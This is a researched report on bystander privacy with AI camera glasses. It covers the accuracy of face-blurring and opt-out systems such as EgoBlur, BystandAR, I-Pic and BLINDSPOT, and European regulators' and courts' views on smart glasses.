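Suppose a man wearing Aria glasses talks to a colleague for ten minutes, and her face is in every frame the colour camera records. At 30 frames a second, that is 18,000 frames. If EgoBlur finds her face in 93.8 percent of them, it misses her face in the other 1,116, which is about 37 seconds of video.

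One clear frame may be enough to identify her, so the chance that at least one slips through matters too. If the software's errors are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely, the chance for n frames is:

P = 1 − 0.938ⁿ

| Time in view | Frames | Average number missed | Chance that at least one is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of a second | 10 | 0.6 | 47% |
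| One second | 30 | 1.9 | 85% |
| Two seconds | 60 | 3.7 | 98% |
| Ten minutes | 18,000 | 1,116 | Almost 100% |

In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A face that is too dark or half outside the picture in one frame will probably be the same in the next, so the software tends to miss it several frames in a row. It might hide a colleague for the full ten minutes if they sit in good light facing the camera, but miss someone at the edge of the picture for several seconds at a time. The average number of missed frames across many people is the same as it would be with independent errors, but fewer people are exposed, and each of them for longer.

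Software that works on a finished recording can fill some short gaps in face detection. If it finds a face in one frame and again two frames later, it can blur the same area in the frame between them. This does not help if it never finds the face.

### What a blurred face gives away

Blurring may not protect a face even when the software finds it. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta's own research laboratory, compared four ways of hiding part of a picture and found that Gaussian blur, the method EgoBlur uses, was the least private. A blur spreads the information around instead of deleting it, and the researchers could reverse common versions well enough to break privacy.

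The researchers assumed the worst case, in which someone knows exactly which software and settings produced the blur, though a stranger who finds a clip online may not. Even in that case, a black box leaves nothing to recover, and a mosaic of large enough squares could not be reliably reversed. The black box made the pictures less useful for training AI models, particularly models that recognise body poses. The mosaic reduced their usefulness much less, so there seems to be little reason to keep using blur for bystanders.

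Someone who already has a list of suspects doesn't need to restore a blurred face to identify it. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), a neural network matched faces blurred with YouTube's tool to the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing. This is closed-set recognition again. An employer who wants to know which of 40 staff members attended a protest, for example, already has such a list.

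Mahloujifar and colleagues did not test whether a person whose face is hidden can still be identified by other details. They give the example of a footballer whose team shirt and number show who he is. Similarly, a former partner may recognise a woman by her coat, her walk, her dog or the friend beside her. EgoBlur blurs only faces and number plates, so her name badge, her house number and the letter in her hand would stay legible. It does not alter the sound, which may include her voice and her name.

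Blurring faces removes only some reflections. If the software finds the receptionist's face in the accounting office, the blur also covers any screen reflected in his eyes or glasses. A screen reflected in a window or a teapot stays visible, and the software must also find any face reflected in a mirror.

### Hiding everyone except the conversation partner

Blurring every face does not suit a wearer who wants to see or record the person they are talking to. In *BystandAR*, Corbett, David-John and colleagues (2023) used the wearer's behaviour to decide whom to leave visible. They call the person the wearer is interacting with the "subject" and use "bystander" only for everyone else, a narrower meaning than in the rest of this report.

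They built the system on Microsoft's HoloLens 2, a headset that tracks its wearer's eyes. It works as follows:

1. The software searches every eighth frame for faces and works out where each one is in the room. In between, the headset's own sense of position keeps each hidden area in place when the wearer's head moves.
2. Every new face starts out hidden, and the software keeps count of how often the wearer looks at it.
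3. A face becomes a subject if the wearer has looked at it for at least 25 percent of the time since it appeared, or for 15 percent while also speaking.
4. The software blacks out all other faces before an app receives the picture. It also hides the subject whenever the wearer looks away.

Corbett and colleagues took the thresholds from research on eye contact. People look at a conversation partner roughly 41 to 73 percent of the time, but looking at a stranger for more than about three seconds becomes uncomfortable.

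Sixteen people took part in the main test. One person wore the headset and spent three minutes questioning a partner about two metres away while one to three others sat, stood or moved around nearby. BystandAR hid 98.14 percent of the bystanders' faces and left the partner visible in 96.27 percent of the frames where it should have. With stricter thresholds it hid 99.32 percent, but the partner's visibility fell to 93.63 percent. The researchers used a face detection program to look for faces that BystandAR had failed to hide, so they would not have counted a face that this program also missed.

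Movement caused about half of the face exposures. The prototype searches for faces about every 0.154 seconds, and a face is about 0.15 metres wide, so someone moving sideways at 0.97 metres a second (0.15 ÷ 0.154) can leave the hidden area before the next search. Most people walk faster than that. Movement made little difference overall in the main test, but in a separate two-minute test with a moving bystander, the share of hidden faces fell to 88.3 percent.

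The same tests show why the wearer's gaze is useful. An older program classified people as subjects or bystanders from the picture alone, using clues such as how far away they were and where they were looking. When the wearer ignored the only person in view, the older program classified that person as the subject in every frame, while BystandAR hid them in every frame.

In *EvaluatAR*, Bukhari, Corbett and colleagues (2026) later looked for situations in which BystandAR fails. They kept the trials identical by playing the same videos in front of a headset. When two faces overlapped or crossed, the original software failed in 15 of 30 trials. It usually mistook the two people for each other, so it hid the partner and exposed the bystander. A revised version that predicts where each face is heading failed in none of the 30.

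The clips were artificial and shown on a screen, and some of the researchers had helped develop BystandAR, but the comparison between the two versions is fair because both were tested on the same clips. The team also found that the software slowed down on all three headsets tested as the number of faces rose from one to twelve, so bystanders are hardest to protect in a crowd.

A more basic objection to BystandAR's design is that wearers can pay attention to people who haven't consented to being filmed, as Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) point out in *BLINDSPOT*. BystandAR protects people in the background, but even when it works perfectly, it exposes the person a wearer has singled out. If a wearer asks a stranger for directions, BystandAR will leave her face visible even though nobody asked her permission. It would also have left visible the faces of the woman in the London shop and Toluwa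 in the airport lounge, because the men who filmed them were looking at them and talking to them.

### Withholding pictures of private rooms and screens

Other researchers tried to withhold entire images. Their work dates from the years of Google Glass and lifelogging cameras, and its accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest.

*PlaceAvoider* (Templeman, Korayem and colleagues, 2014) let wearers list rooms whose pictures their camera should not share. The wearer first photographed each room, such as a bathroom at home or an office where student records lay around. From these photos, the software learned distinctive details, such as the corners of objects, and each room's general colours and textures. It then compared new pictures with the listed rooms and could hold back any match until the wearer had reviewed it.

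Many pictures from wearable cameras are blurred or show only a bare wall. PlaceAvoider therefore analyzed pictures in sequence, since someone who was in the bedroom a moment ago is probably still there. Location data helped identify the building, but the software still needed the pictures because a camera in a hallway may point into a bathroom. Templeman and colleagues tested the software on five sets of pictures and reported that it found photos of listed rooms with high probability.

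This mostly protects the wearer and the people they live or work with, because the wearer has to photograph private rooms in advance. A guest who wears the glasses to a party is unlikely to have photographed the host's bathroom. The software could also run on a remote server, but then the glasses would have to send it pictures of private rooms before it could identify them as private.

Screens are easier to recognise in unfamiliar places because they look much the same everywhere. Korayem and colleagues trained a neural network on nearly 10,000 pictures from their own lifelogs and tested it on 2,742 pictures from the week-long student study. It correctly classified 91.5 percent of them as showing a screen or not. Always answering "no screen" would have been correct for 71.4 percent.

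The software missed about 15 percent of the pictures that had a monitor (117 pictures). Most of these misses did little harm, because many of the monitors showed video games or were less than half visible. Only about 7 percent of the missed pictures showed a program likely to contain something sensitive, such as Facebook or Skype. The software also raised 116 false alarms, often because of windows, mirrors and framed photos.

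A more cautious setting caught 95 percent of the monitors, but about 40 percent of the pictures it flagged had no monitor. In this set of photos, it would withhold about 500 harmless pictures, a quarter of all those without a monitor. A lifelogger with thousands of pictures a day might not miss them, but losing that many would be a serious problem for a blind wearer who relies on the camera to find out what is on the desk.

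Withholding only the sensitive screens would be less wasteful, but the software was poor at telling programs apart. It chose the right category out of four only 54 percent of the time, even on pictures from the researchers' own lifelogs.

Newer software can search images for things that a person names in words, without training on thousands of examples of each. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* used this method for people and number plates. A similar filter could look for "computer screen" or "letter", although the study did not try this. Such a filter might not work reliably everywhere, because the study found that instructions written for one country's number plates worked poorly elsewhere.

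### Filtering before the picture leaves

When the software acts matters as much as how accurate it is. BystandAR runs on the headset and hides faces before an app can use the picture. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou showed that an ordinary phone, a Google Pixel 8 Pro, can also find, follow and blur faces in video at 30 frames a second before storing or sending it. They mainly wanted to let bystanders signal their wishes, but the blurring works without a signal.

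Hiding faces on the device drains the battery and can reduce accuracy. BystandAR shortened the HoloLens 2's battery life of two to three hours by an estimated 12 to 15 minutes. When it searched every frame for faces instead of every eighth, the headset ran at only 11.5 frames a second while hiding them, far below the 60 that Microsoft recommends. Faster detectors can miss more faces. MediaPipe, which is designed for speed, detected only 53.3 percent of the faces in the colour footage from Aria, compared with 93.8 percent for EgoBlur. According to Meta's documentation, EgoBlur's two models for the second-generation Aria glasses are each about 400 megabytes, which is a lot for a pair of glasses but not for a phone.

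Bystanders should be easier to hide when the wearer asks about a parking sign than in live video. The question needs only one photo, which has to pass through the wearer's phone anyway, and the wearer would hardly notice if the phone took another second to hide a passer-by.

The phone could also read the sign and send only the words to the AI model, so her picture would never reach Meta. This works for signs and menus, but answering a question about a sick plant or a strange rash requires the picture itself. A description also protects bystanders only if it leaves them out, and the metadata in Meta's "super sensing" proposal might include them.

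Another option is to train the AI model to refuse to describe or name people. This could stop a casual wearer from getting a stranger's age or religion from the model. But the refusal comes after the picture has reached the model, so the picture can still be stored, reviewed or used for training. The wearer can also send it to a different model that answers.

### Who has to be trusted

Bystanders recorded by Aria glasses have to trust Meta. According to Meta's *PROJECT ARIA GLASSES*, the glasses store recordings temporarily and the wearer then uploads them to Meta for blurring, so unblurred images of bystanders exist both on the glasses and at Meta before the software hides anyone. Meta also trains research participants not to record in places such as restrooms and prayer rooms, and they must stop or delete a recording if someone nearby asks. People who buy camera glasses in a shop don't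 get this training.

Outsiders can examine EgoBlur, as the driving study did, because Project Aria offers the models to other researchers and developers under an open licence. They cannot examine the filter on pictures from Meta's consumer glasses in the same way, and workers in Kenya described seeing very private material despite the filter.

Even when images are filtered on the device, bystanders have to trust the company that makes the glasses. BystandAR is meant to protect people from a malicious app, but the operating system still receives every unfiltered image. Corbett and colleagues write that BystandAR would have to be part of the operating system, since the HoloLens 2 runs only one app at a time and their prototype could not filter images before another app received them. The company could then remove the filter in an update.

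The wearer can defeat the filter too, by staring at a stranger until the software classifies her as a subject. Corbett and colleagues argue that she and others would notice the staring. That is true across a table, but staring is harder to notice in a crowd or behind dark lenses.

Wang and colleagues found that automatic protection conflicts with wearers' control over their own devices, because the software restricts what they can record. A father filming his daughter's birthday would be annoyed to find black boxes over her friends or the girl herself. But if he can turn the filter off for the party, he can also turn it off on a train, leaving the other passengers unprotected.

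### Uses that need faces

Some apps need to see a face to work. Corbett and colleagues describe a nurse whose headset recognises a patient and displays their medical record, while a relative sits beside the bed and other patients are nearby. If the app received all their faces, it might show the wrong person's record. A filter that lets through only the patient's face makes the app safer as well as more private.

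The same method suits blind wearers less well. Someone who cannot see a face may not look towards it, so a blind wearer's gaze is a weak clue to who they are talking with. A blind wearer who asks who is in the room also wants to know about people they have not yet spoken to, and BystandAR would hide them.

If software hid only the faces, he could still get answers to many of his questions. A picture with black boxes over the faces shows how many people are at a table, where the empty chair is and whether someone is waving, but not whether the person waving is his sister or whether she is smiling.

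## Can bystanders tell the glasses to leave them out?

Software that hides faces automatically ignores what each bystander wants. One person may be happy to appear in a stranger's holiday video, while a woman hiding from a former partner may need to stay out of it. Researchers have therefore built systems that let bystanders state a preference, which the camera follows.

The difficult part is matching the request to a face. Suppose the receptionist's phone broadcasts "leave me out" over Bluetooth while the visitor's camera has four people in view. The message alone doesn't identify which of the four sent it, and the sender may not be in view at all, because Bluetooth passes through walls. The camera can identify the sender by recognising the receptionist's face or by working out where the signal came from.

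### Phones that broadcast a preference

Aditya, Sen and colleagues (2016), in *I-Pic*, took the first approach. They began with an online survey of 227 people about being photographed. Only 12.7 percent gave the same answer for every situation, and people were strictest about beaches, gyms and hospitals. A badge that always means "no photos" would suit few of them, so I-Pic lets people choose by place and time whether cameras should show or blur their face. It works as follows:

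1. The bystander registers once by sending about 15 portraits to a server she trusts, which learns to recognise her.
2. Her phone regularly broadcasts her current choice in encrypted form, with the address of that server.
3. When someone nearby takes a photo, their device finds the faces and turns each into a faceprint of 128 numbers.
4. The device and the servers compare the faceprints with hers under encryption. If one matches, the device receives the key to her choice and applies it.
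5. The device blurs every face it cannot match.

The encryption is there because a phone that openly broadcast its owner's faceprint would let the neighbours identify her through the wall. To compare two faces, I-Pic multiplies each number in the new faceprint (v) by the corresponding number in the server's description of her face (w) and adds up the results:

s = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v₁₂₈w₁₂₈

The face counts as hers if s is above a threshold, E. Her server can calculate s without decrypting the faceprint, because the encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The score must also stay hidden from the photographer's device, because someone misusing the device could reconstruct her description from many scores. Her server therefore adds a random number r to the score, and a second encrypted calculation checks only whether s + r is greater than E + r. Only the device receives the result.

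Fifteen volunteers registered and carried phones while the team took photos on a campus, in offices and at parties. In a sample of 687 faces, I-Pic violated the person's privacy choice in 14 percent of cases, mostly because the software had not found the face.

That figure understates the risk to people who want to stay hidden. Many of the people in the photos had not registered, so the researchers assigned choices to them. They set all 185 people who were posing to "show" and picked "show" or "blur" at random for the other 502. I-Pic can wrongly expose only people who want blurring. If about half of the 502 were set to "blur", the 97 faces it wrongly exposed were nearly four in ten of that group.

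I-Pic was also slow, often taking 25 seconds to find the faces in one photo. That no longer matters much, since a recent phone can find and blur faces in live video.

*Cardea* (2016) describes a similar system in which a cloud server recognises registered people. Their wishes can depend on the location, the type of scene and who else is in the picture. *Privacy Intelligence* (2020), a survey of image privacy research, objects that both systems need an outside cloud service and protect only people who have registered. The second criticism does not apply to I-Pic, which blurs unregistered faces by default. But I-Pic also blurs faces that the photographer is entitled to show. Only 55 of 120 photos kept all such faces, mainly because I-Pic failed to recognise bystanders who had no objection.

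### Gestures, lights and radio tags

A hand gesture requires no phone or registration. In *Your smart glasses' camera bothers me!*, Koelle, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2018) explored gestures people could use to opt in to or out of being recorded by smart glasses. According to Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, Koelle and colleagues looked for gestures that people would find socially acceptable but did not build a working system.

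In BLINDSPOT, Al Aaraj and Markopoulou built three ways for bystanders to signal that they want to be blurred. The software leaves each person visible until that person asks for blurring, and it matches the request to a face by position instead of recognising anyone. They tested it on a phone, not on glasses, at up to 10 metres, the furthest distance at which it could reliably find faces.

| | Hand swipe | LED pin | Radio tag |
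|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at 1 m | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Correct at 3 m | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Correct at 10 m | Out of range | 85% | 95% |
| Correct with six people moving, 2 to 6 m away | 82.5% | 81.7% | 90% |
| False triggers in the same test | 9.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Typical delay | 0.2 seconds | 0.65 seconds | 2 seconds |

The single-person figures come from 20 attempts each, so a gap of five percentage points is one attempt.

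To use the hand swipe, a bystander moves a hand across their face in one direction to ask for blurring and in the other to cancel it. The software checks that the hand and face appear to be the same distance away, so that one person cannot easily signal for another. It cannot reliably detect hands beyond 3 metres, which seems inconsistent with the result for six people standing up to 6 metres away. Ordinary movements sometimes triggered it by mistake, which is more serious when it reveals someone who had asked to be hidden than when it blurs someone willing to be seen.

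The LED pin flashes an 18-bit code, one bit per frame of video, which takes 0.6 seconds at 30 frames a second. Four of the bits let the software check for errors, which helps explain why there were no false triggers. BystandARIA, the same researchers' earlier LED system, ran at only 20 frames a second. It was right 85 percent of the time on average and 80 percent at its maximum tested range of 4 metres.

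Strong light remains a problem because the software can mistake bright surroundings for the LED. At 10 metres, accuracy fell to 65 percent in the brightest test. That test used 1,000 lux, which the researchers describe as a sunny day outdoors, although full daylight is usually at least ten times brighter. The camera also needs a short, fixed exposure to read the flashes, which could spoil the wearer's pictures.

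The radio tag uses ultra-wideband, a technology in some newer phones that measures distance and direction with very short radio pulses. The tag sends its request over Bluetooth, the camera phone measures where the tag is, and the software blurs the face at that spot. This works in any lighting and doesn't require the bystander to make a visible gesture. But it takes two seconds, and in that time a person walking at normal speed covers about 2.4 metres and may have left the picture.

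Five people tried all three methods, and four liked the tag best, mainly because it was discreet. Some wanted to look at the recording phone to check that it had blurred them. Most AI glasses have no display, so a bystander could not check.

### Does the camera have to recognise people to leave them out?

I-Pic and Cardea need information about a person's appearance to hide her. Someone who dislikes face recognition may reasonably refuse to register her face, even for protection against it.

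| System | What the bystander carries or does | What the camera must detect | What the system learns about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-Pic | A phone, after registering her face | Her face and a Bluetooth message | Her server holds her face data; the camera learns her choice if she is in the photo |
| Cardea | Registers her face; gestures are optional | Her face, the scene and any gesture | A cloud server recognises her and holds her wishes |
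| BLINDSPOT, hand swipe | Moves her hand | Her face and hand | Her choice |
| BLINDSPOT, LED pin | Wears a flashing pin | Her face and the light | Her choice |
| BLINDSPOT, radio tag | Carries a tag, or perhaps a phone in future | Her face and a radio signal | Her choice, her exact position and her tag's Bluetooth address |

I-Pic's encryption answers part of the objection, because a stranger's camera cannot use the system to collect faceprints of people it has not photographed. A bystander still has to trust her own server. If it worked together with the photographer's server, the two could also extract the faceprints of people in the photo.

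BLINDSPOT avoids faceprints, but it treats any face that has been out of view for more than a second as new. People wearing glasses turn their heads often, so a friend having coffee with the wearer might have to repeat the swipe every few minutes. A pin could repeat its message automatically, and I-Pic can apply a saved preference because it recognises the person. A camera that hides everyone by default would need neither repeated messages nor recognition, since only people who wanted to appear would have to signal.

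### Who should have to act?

Requiring a gesture, a pin or an app puts the work on bystanders, who never asked to be filmed. A wearer interviewed by Wang and colleagues called this "transferring the burden to the victim". An app also excludes people without a smartphone, and bystanders can't use a gesture unless they know about the camera.

The simplest alternative is for the wearer to ask, which works among friends but not in a station. *The Privacy Mediation Cards* (Koelle and Boll, 2019) presents the options as a set of cards for designers of smart glasses. One card, from the University of Oldenburg's *Browse Cards*, shows a wearer telling three people that he is recording and asking if that is all right.

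Two projects instead protect bystanders by default. *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026) describes SITARA, a prototype that blurs faces as the camera captures them, can replace them with artificial ones, and restores the real faces only if the bystander consents. *See Me If You Can* (2026) reports interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders about a similar opt-in design. The bystanders considered it essential and wanted even stronger anonymisation. The wearers appreciated the safeguards but found the pictures visually limiting, and wanted to turn the protection on only in relevant situations.

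Hiding people by default is the better answer to the objection that opting out burdens bystanders, since the wearer benefits from the recording and should do the work. But this shifts the burden to the wearer, so a blind wearer would need a friend's consent before the glasses could describe the friend's smile.

### What if the camera ignores the request?

None of these signals works on a camera that isn't built to receive them. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou call the lack of a common standard a significant hurdle. BLINDSPOT responds to a swipe, while the design that Wang and colleagues showed their participants used an open palm for "stop", so a bystander could make a gesture that one camera recognizes and another doesn't.

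Aditya and colleagues reply that courtesy is enough, because they meant to help considerate people respect others' wishes, not to stop a determined photographer, who could use another camera. In their survey, 96 percent said they cared about bystanders' privacy when taking pictures. However, the researchers had advertised the survey through their own mailing lists and social networks, and it is easy to say you care. The students who wore lifelogging cameras rarely withheld a photo to protect bystanders' privacy.

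Opt-outs that rely on the wearer's courtesy also fail where bystanders need protection most. Hong (2026) reports in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* that University of Sydney researchers studied more than 350 videos of men approaching women in public and classified the behaviour in 60 percent as potentially harassing. The harassment was more severe when the recording device seemed more covert. People who film covertly are unlikely to choose a camera that lets bystanders opt out.

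A maker could take that choice away from the wearer by building the system into every pair. Meta sells most AI glasses, so its decision alone would cover most of the market. The protections Meta describes so far are the recording light and the removal of identifying information, and neither lets bystanders state a preference. A campus or an office could act sooner for the cameras it controls. *Assisting Users in a World Full of Cameras* describes an early trial on two campuses in which people could find nearby cameras and choose whether to have their faces obscured.

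### Where wearers and bystanders disagree

Wang and colleagues surveyed 525 wearers and bystanders about six situations: a street, a shopping mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym. Both groups answered on seven-point scales. On average, wearers rated recording as more reasonable than not in all six, even among strangers in a gym (4.17). Bystanders were most worried about the gym, with an average concern of 5.46.

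The researchers asked about ten kinds of information or protection, such as learning the purpose of a recording, face blurring and automatic deletion. Overall, wearers and bystanders differed significantly on only two. Bystanders wanted more say over the sharing of recordings than wearers would give them, and more often expected wearers to ask first. Both differences were especially large in the gym. The two groups therefore disagree less about telling people that a camera is on than about letting them refuse.

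Depending on the place, 52 to 80 percent of bystanders said they would avoid the camera, and 26 to 51 percent said they would ask the wearer to stop. In the meeting room, 35 percent said they would accept being recorded, compared with 10 to 15 percent elsewhere.

Wearers and bystanders agreed that the recording light is not enough. The most popular addition among bystanders was a sound, supported by 72 percent of them and 59 percent of wearers. More bystanders than wearers wanted phone notifications (41 against 25 percent), while wearers preferred to tell people themselves (60 against 35 percent).

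In the paired interviews about 12 privacy technologies, the experienced wearers and the specialists in human-computer interaction also chose which ones suited each kind of place:

- In public places, 80 percent of each group chose a ring of lights around the camera. No wearer chose gestures, and one pointed out that at a tourist site he might have to deal with 100 people.
- In offices and similar places, there was more support for phones that broadcast preferences and for apps that ask each person's permission. Half the specialists chose audio alerts.
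- In gyms and changing rooms, 60 to 70 percent chose cameras that switch off automatically based on location, although GPS cannot tell one floor of a building from another.

These choices are better evidence of what wearers might tolerate than of what bystanders would accept, because the specialists were not ordinary bystanders. The survey is also limited because all its participants were in China, more than 80 percent had a degree, and fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used camera glasses. Still, the results suggest that systems like I-Pic are more likely to succeed in a meeting room, where a few people stay for an hour, than on a street.

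One wearer suggested doing without the technology: "Just tell the glasses wearer 'don't record me,' isn't that better?" Asking often would be better, provided the bystander has noticed the camera and feels able to speak up.

### What people do without the makers' help

Some people have turned to an app instead of waiting for manufacturers to act. Hong reports that Nearby Glasses, which warns its user about Bluetooth signals from smart glasses, had more than 100,000 downloads on Google Play by August 2026. Its developer, Yves Jeanrenaud, calls it "an imperfect approach". No one seems to have published a test of how often it misses glasses or raises a false alarm.

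Researchers have tested accessories more, though not necessarily against today's glasses. Wang and colleagues describe FacePET, a wearable that shines infrared light to interfere with cameras. They say such devices have worked in experiments but are impractical, since people would have to carry special equipment in case they met a camera. Results from one camera may not apply to another, because cameras filter out different amounts of infrared light.

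A bystander who wears a printed code on their clothing still depends on other people's technology. Aditya and colleagues describe a barcode that signals an image server to scramble the bystander's face, which only the bystander can later restore. A server that does not act on the barcode would leave the face unscrambled. A bystander also cannot use the same barcode to express different wishes at work and at a party.

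The oddest idea is to sing or play a Disney song. According to a theory on social media, the video would then be taken down because Disney enforces its copyright strictly. Hong reports no test of this, and a platform's software might not recognise a song that a bystander sings herself. Even if the trick worked, it would only remove a video after someone posted it, and would not stop the recording or keep the pictures off Meta's servers.

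Gene Kang, a partner at the law firm Rivkin Radler, told Hong that the person in the video would have no copyright claim either, because she doesn't own the song. He suggested looking into privacy claims instead.

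## What does the law require of makers and wearers?

A bystander has more legal rights in the European Union than in most of the United States. In the EU, a company generally needs a legal reason to have her picture. In the US, people are mostly free to film in public, but the law restricts particular acts, such as secretly recording a private conversation. In both places, she can do little until she finds out that someone recorded her.

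### When private filming is exempt from EU law

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information about an identifiable person, including a recognisable face or voice. Its main duties apply to the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to use the information. A controller must tell people what it does with their data and have a legal basis for doing it. For AI glasses, the most likely bases are consent and a "legitimate interest", which is valid only if the interests of the person recorded do not outweigh it.

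The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activity. Without this household exemption, a father would need a legal basis to film the guests at his daughter's birthday party.

The EU's highest court limited the exemption in 2014, in a case about a home camera. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had fixed it under his roof after someone repeatedly broke his windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. When someone broke another window, the recording led police to two suspects, and one of them questioned whether the camera was legal. The court held that a camera covering even part of a public space points outwards from its owner's private setting, so the exemption did not apply. Ryneš therefore had to follow data protection law, but the camera could still be legal because protecting his home and family could count as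 a legitimate interest.

The judgment fits always-on glasses best, because Ryneš's camera also recorded continuously, overwriting old footage when its disk was full. It is harder to apply to one photo of a parking sign. If every picture taken in a street fell outside the exemption, millions of tourists would owe strangers a privacy notice. Regulators have not gone that far, but they disagree on how much the exemption covers.

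### What Europe's regulators said in October 2026

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) on 13 October 2026 and describes it as "preliminary reflections". According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, the statement is not a set of formal guidelines, binds no particular company and names no maker. But the regulators who agreed on it also enforce the GDPR, under which fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

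The EDPB's main concern is that the glasses look so much like ordinary ones that they can record people almost unnoticed. Their microphones can also pick up conversations that do not involve the wearer. People who think they might be recorded may act less spontaneously, even if nobody is recording them. The EDPB considers their use especially sensitive in places like hospitals, schools, changing rooms and swimming pools. At work, it sees risks to both employees and confidential business information.

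The EDPB considers the responsibilities of the wearer and the companies separately. A wearer who shares a photo only with a friend, or translates something for personal use in a private context, is exempt. The exemption ends if the wearer posts the photo on a public social media account or uses the glasses for work or politics. The companies cannot rely on the wearer's exemption. A company can be a controller if its AI analyses a picture that includes other people to answer the wearer's question.

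Suppose the traveller with the parking question is in Spain. The traveller may be exempt, but Meta still needs a legal basis for handling the picture of the woman walking past, and must inform her. On the EDPB's reading, Meta has its own duties however well the wearer behaves, so it cannot leave the responsibility to individuals, as its spokesperson did.

Informing her is difficult because Meta cannot contact her. According to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), a blog post that quotes much of the statement, the EDPB thinks privacy notices are not enough and that current indicators leave many people unaware. It suggests lights visible in many conditions, sounds such as a shutter click, spoken commands, phone alerts for people who want them, and frames that look less like ordinary glasses. It also says that these signals should be impossible or difficult to disable, and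 that the glasses should not record while something covers the indicator. Meta's recording light is white, and the EDPB warns in a footnote that people could mistake a white LED for a reflection or the glare of the sun.

The EDPB also wants bystanders to know when a company processes their data, which is hard to reconcile with a light that stays off when AI features are in use. Meta could argue that removing identifying details makes the warning unnecessary, but bystanders cannot check what the software removed.

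The strictest part of the statement concerns AI training. The EDPB thinks companies would struggle to get valid consent from people they have no relationship with, and consent after the recording would come too late. It does not rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis, but considers it "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for training because bystanders often don't know they are being recorded and wouldn't expect a company to train AI on the recording. It takes the same view of commercial uses that go beyond the service the wearer asked for. Using a picture to answer the parking question is therefore easier to justify than keeping it to improve the model.

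The EDPB is less specific about face recognition. It warns that combining the glasses with face or voice recognition poses a high risk to people's rights in public spaces and raises "unprecedented questions regarding societal choices", which suggests it sees part of the decision as political.

### Filming to have proof

The EDPB published the statement with a study it had commissioned from a French sociologist. For the study, *The connected gaze*, Bruna (2026) interviewed seven wearers and 15 other people between March and August 2026. Wearers liked being able to film what they saw without stopping to take out a phone. One was frustrated to have forgotten the glasses on a beach walk, because a phone seemed a poor substitute.

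Bruna also found that people use the glasses, or would like to use them, to gather evidence in everyday life. This complicates the household exemption. A woman who films a hostile neighbour on the pavement is acting for personal reasons, but so was Ryneš. The recording could also protect her from a false accusation. Banning all unannounced filming would remove that protection, but allowing it whenever someone wanted proof would let people watch each other constantly.

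The study can't show how common this is, because it included only seven wearers, and Bruna found most of them through online groups for fans of the glasses.

### Hamburg's stricter view of wearers

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had already gone further in a 53-page report on the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses, published in September 2026 after the regulator took a pair apart and examined the app. According to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026), the regulator reasoned that a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers on a train is more like someone wearing a body camera than a grandparent filming a party, so the exemption does not reliably apply. The commuter then becomes a controller, alongside Meta, and needs a legal basis.

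The regulator thinks a wearer will rarely have a legal basis for recording strangers. Consent must come before the recording, and a light that people easily overlook doesn't give them enough information to consent. The wearer would have to do more, such as say aloud that they are recording or wear a visible sign. Wearers usually can't rely on legitimate interest either, because people don't notice glasses recording the way they notice a raised phone. According to Reuter (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, the regulator's report concludes that recording anyone outside the wearer's close friends and family will be unlawful except in rare cases.

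Blind and low-vision wearers may be one of those exceptions. Their interest in finding their way and taking part in social life could outweigh a bystander's interests, though the regulator wants to judge each case separately. It notes that other people can often recognise such wearers by a cane or guide dog. That helps explain the camera, but a person with poor sight who uses neither may need the glasses just as much.

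In Europe, Meta trains its AI on wearers' interactions with the assistant unless they object. The regulator argues that once a wearer's material is used for training, the activity is no longer private, and the wearer and Meta become jointly responsible for other people's data in that material. A wearer who never opened the settings could therefore lose the exemption for private activity because of Meta's default.

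Meta has had more success defending its AI training in court. In May 2025 a court in Cologne found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Hamburg's regulator considers glasses different, because Facebook and Instagram users had published the material themselves, and Meta had told them about the training and let them object. The woman at the parking sign had not published the footage of herself, been told about the training or been given a chance to object.

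Other lawyers see less of a problem. In *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, the law firm Noerr warns that Germany risks becoming an outlier in Europe, as it did over Google Street View, while other countries offer guidance on using the glasses. The argument has some force, since phones also record strangers in public and regulators do not treat every phone user as a data controller. But it is weaker for AI training, which happens on Meta's servers and serves Meta's purposes.

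Hamburg's view is also hard to put into practice, because regulators cannot investigate every wearer, and Ireland's regulator, not Hamburg's, leads most GDPR cases against Meta. Telling wearers they are liable may make already careful people more cautious, but it puts little pressure on Meta, which designed the recording light and the default settings.

### Lawsuits in Germany and the Netherlands

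Sellers arguably ought to tell wearers if they can break the law just by using the glasses in public. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Ray-Ban on this ground on 24 November 2026. The complaint concerns notices missing from Ray-Ban's online shop, according to iBusiness' *Smart Glasses*.

Reports differ on whether the federation's second action has begun. Soares and iBusiness write that it has started proceedings against Meta, and Soares says they concern misleading advertising. Bergt (2026), in *Smart Glasses*, says the lawsuit is only planned. These accounts could both be right if the proceedings so far consist of a formal warning, which German consumer groups usually send before they sue. Like the American buyers' lawsuits, these actions concern what customers learned before they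 paid, so they would help bystanders only if better-informed customers bought fewer glasses or used them differently.

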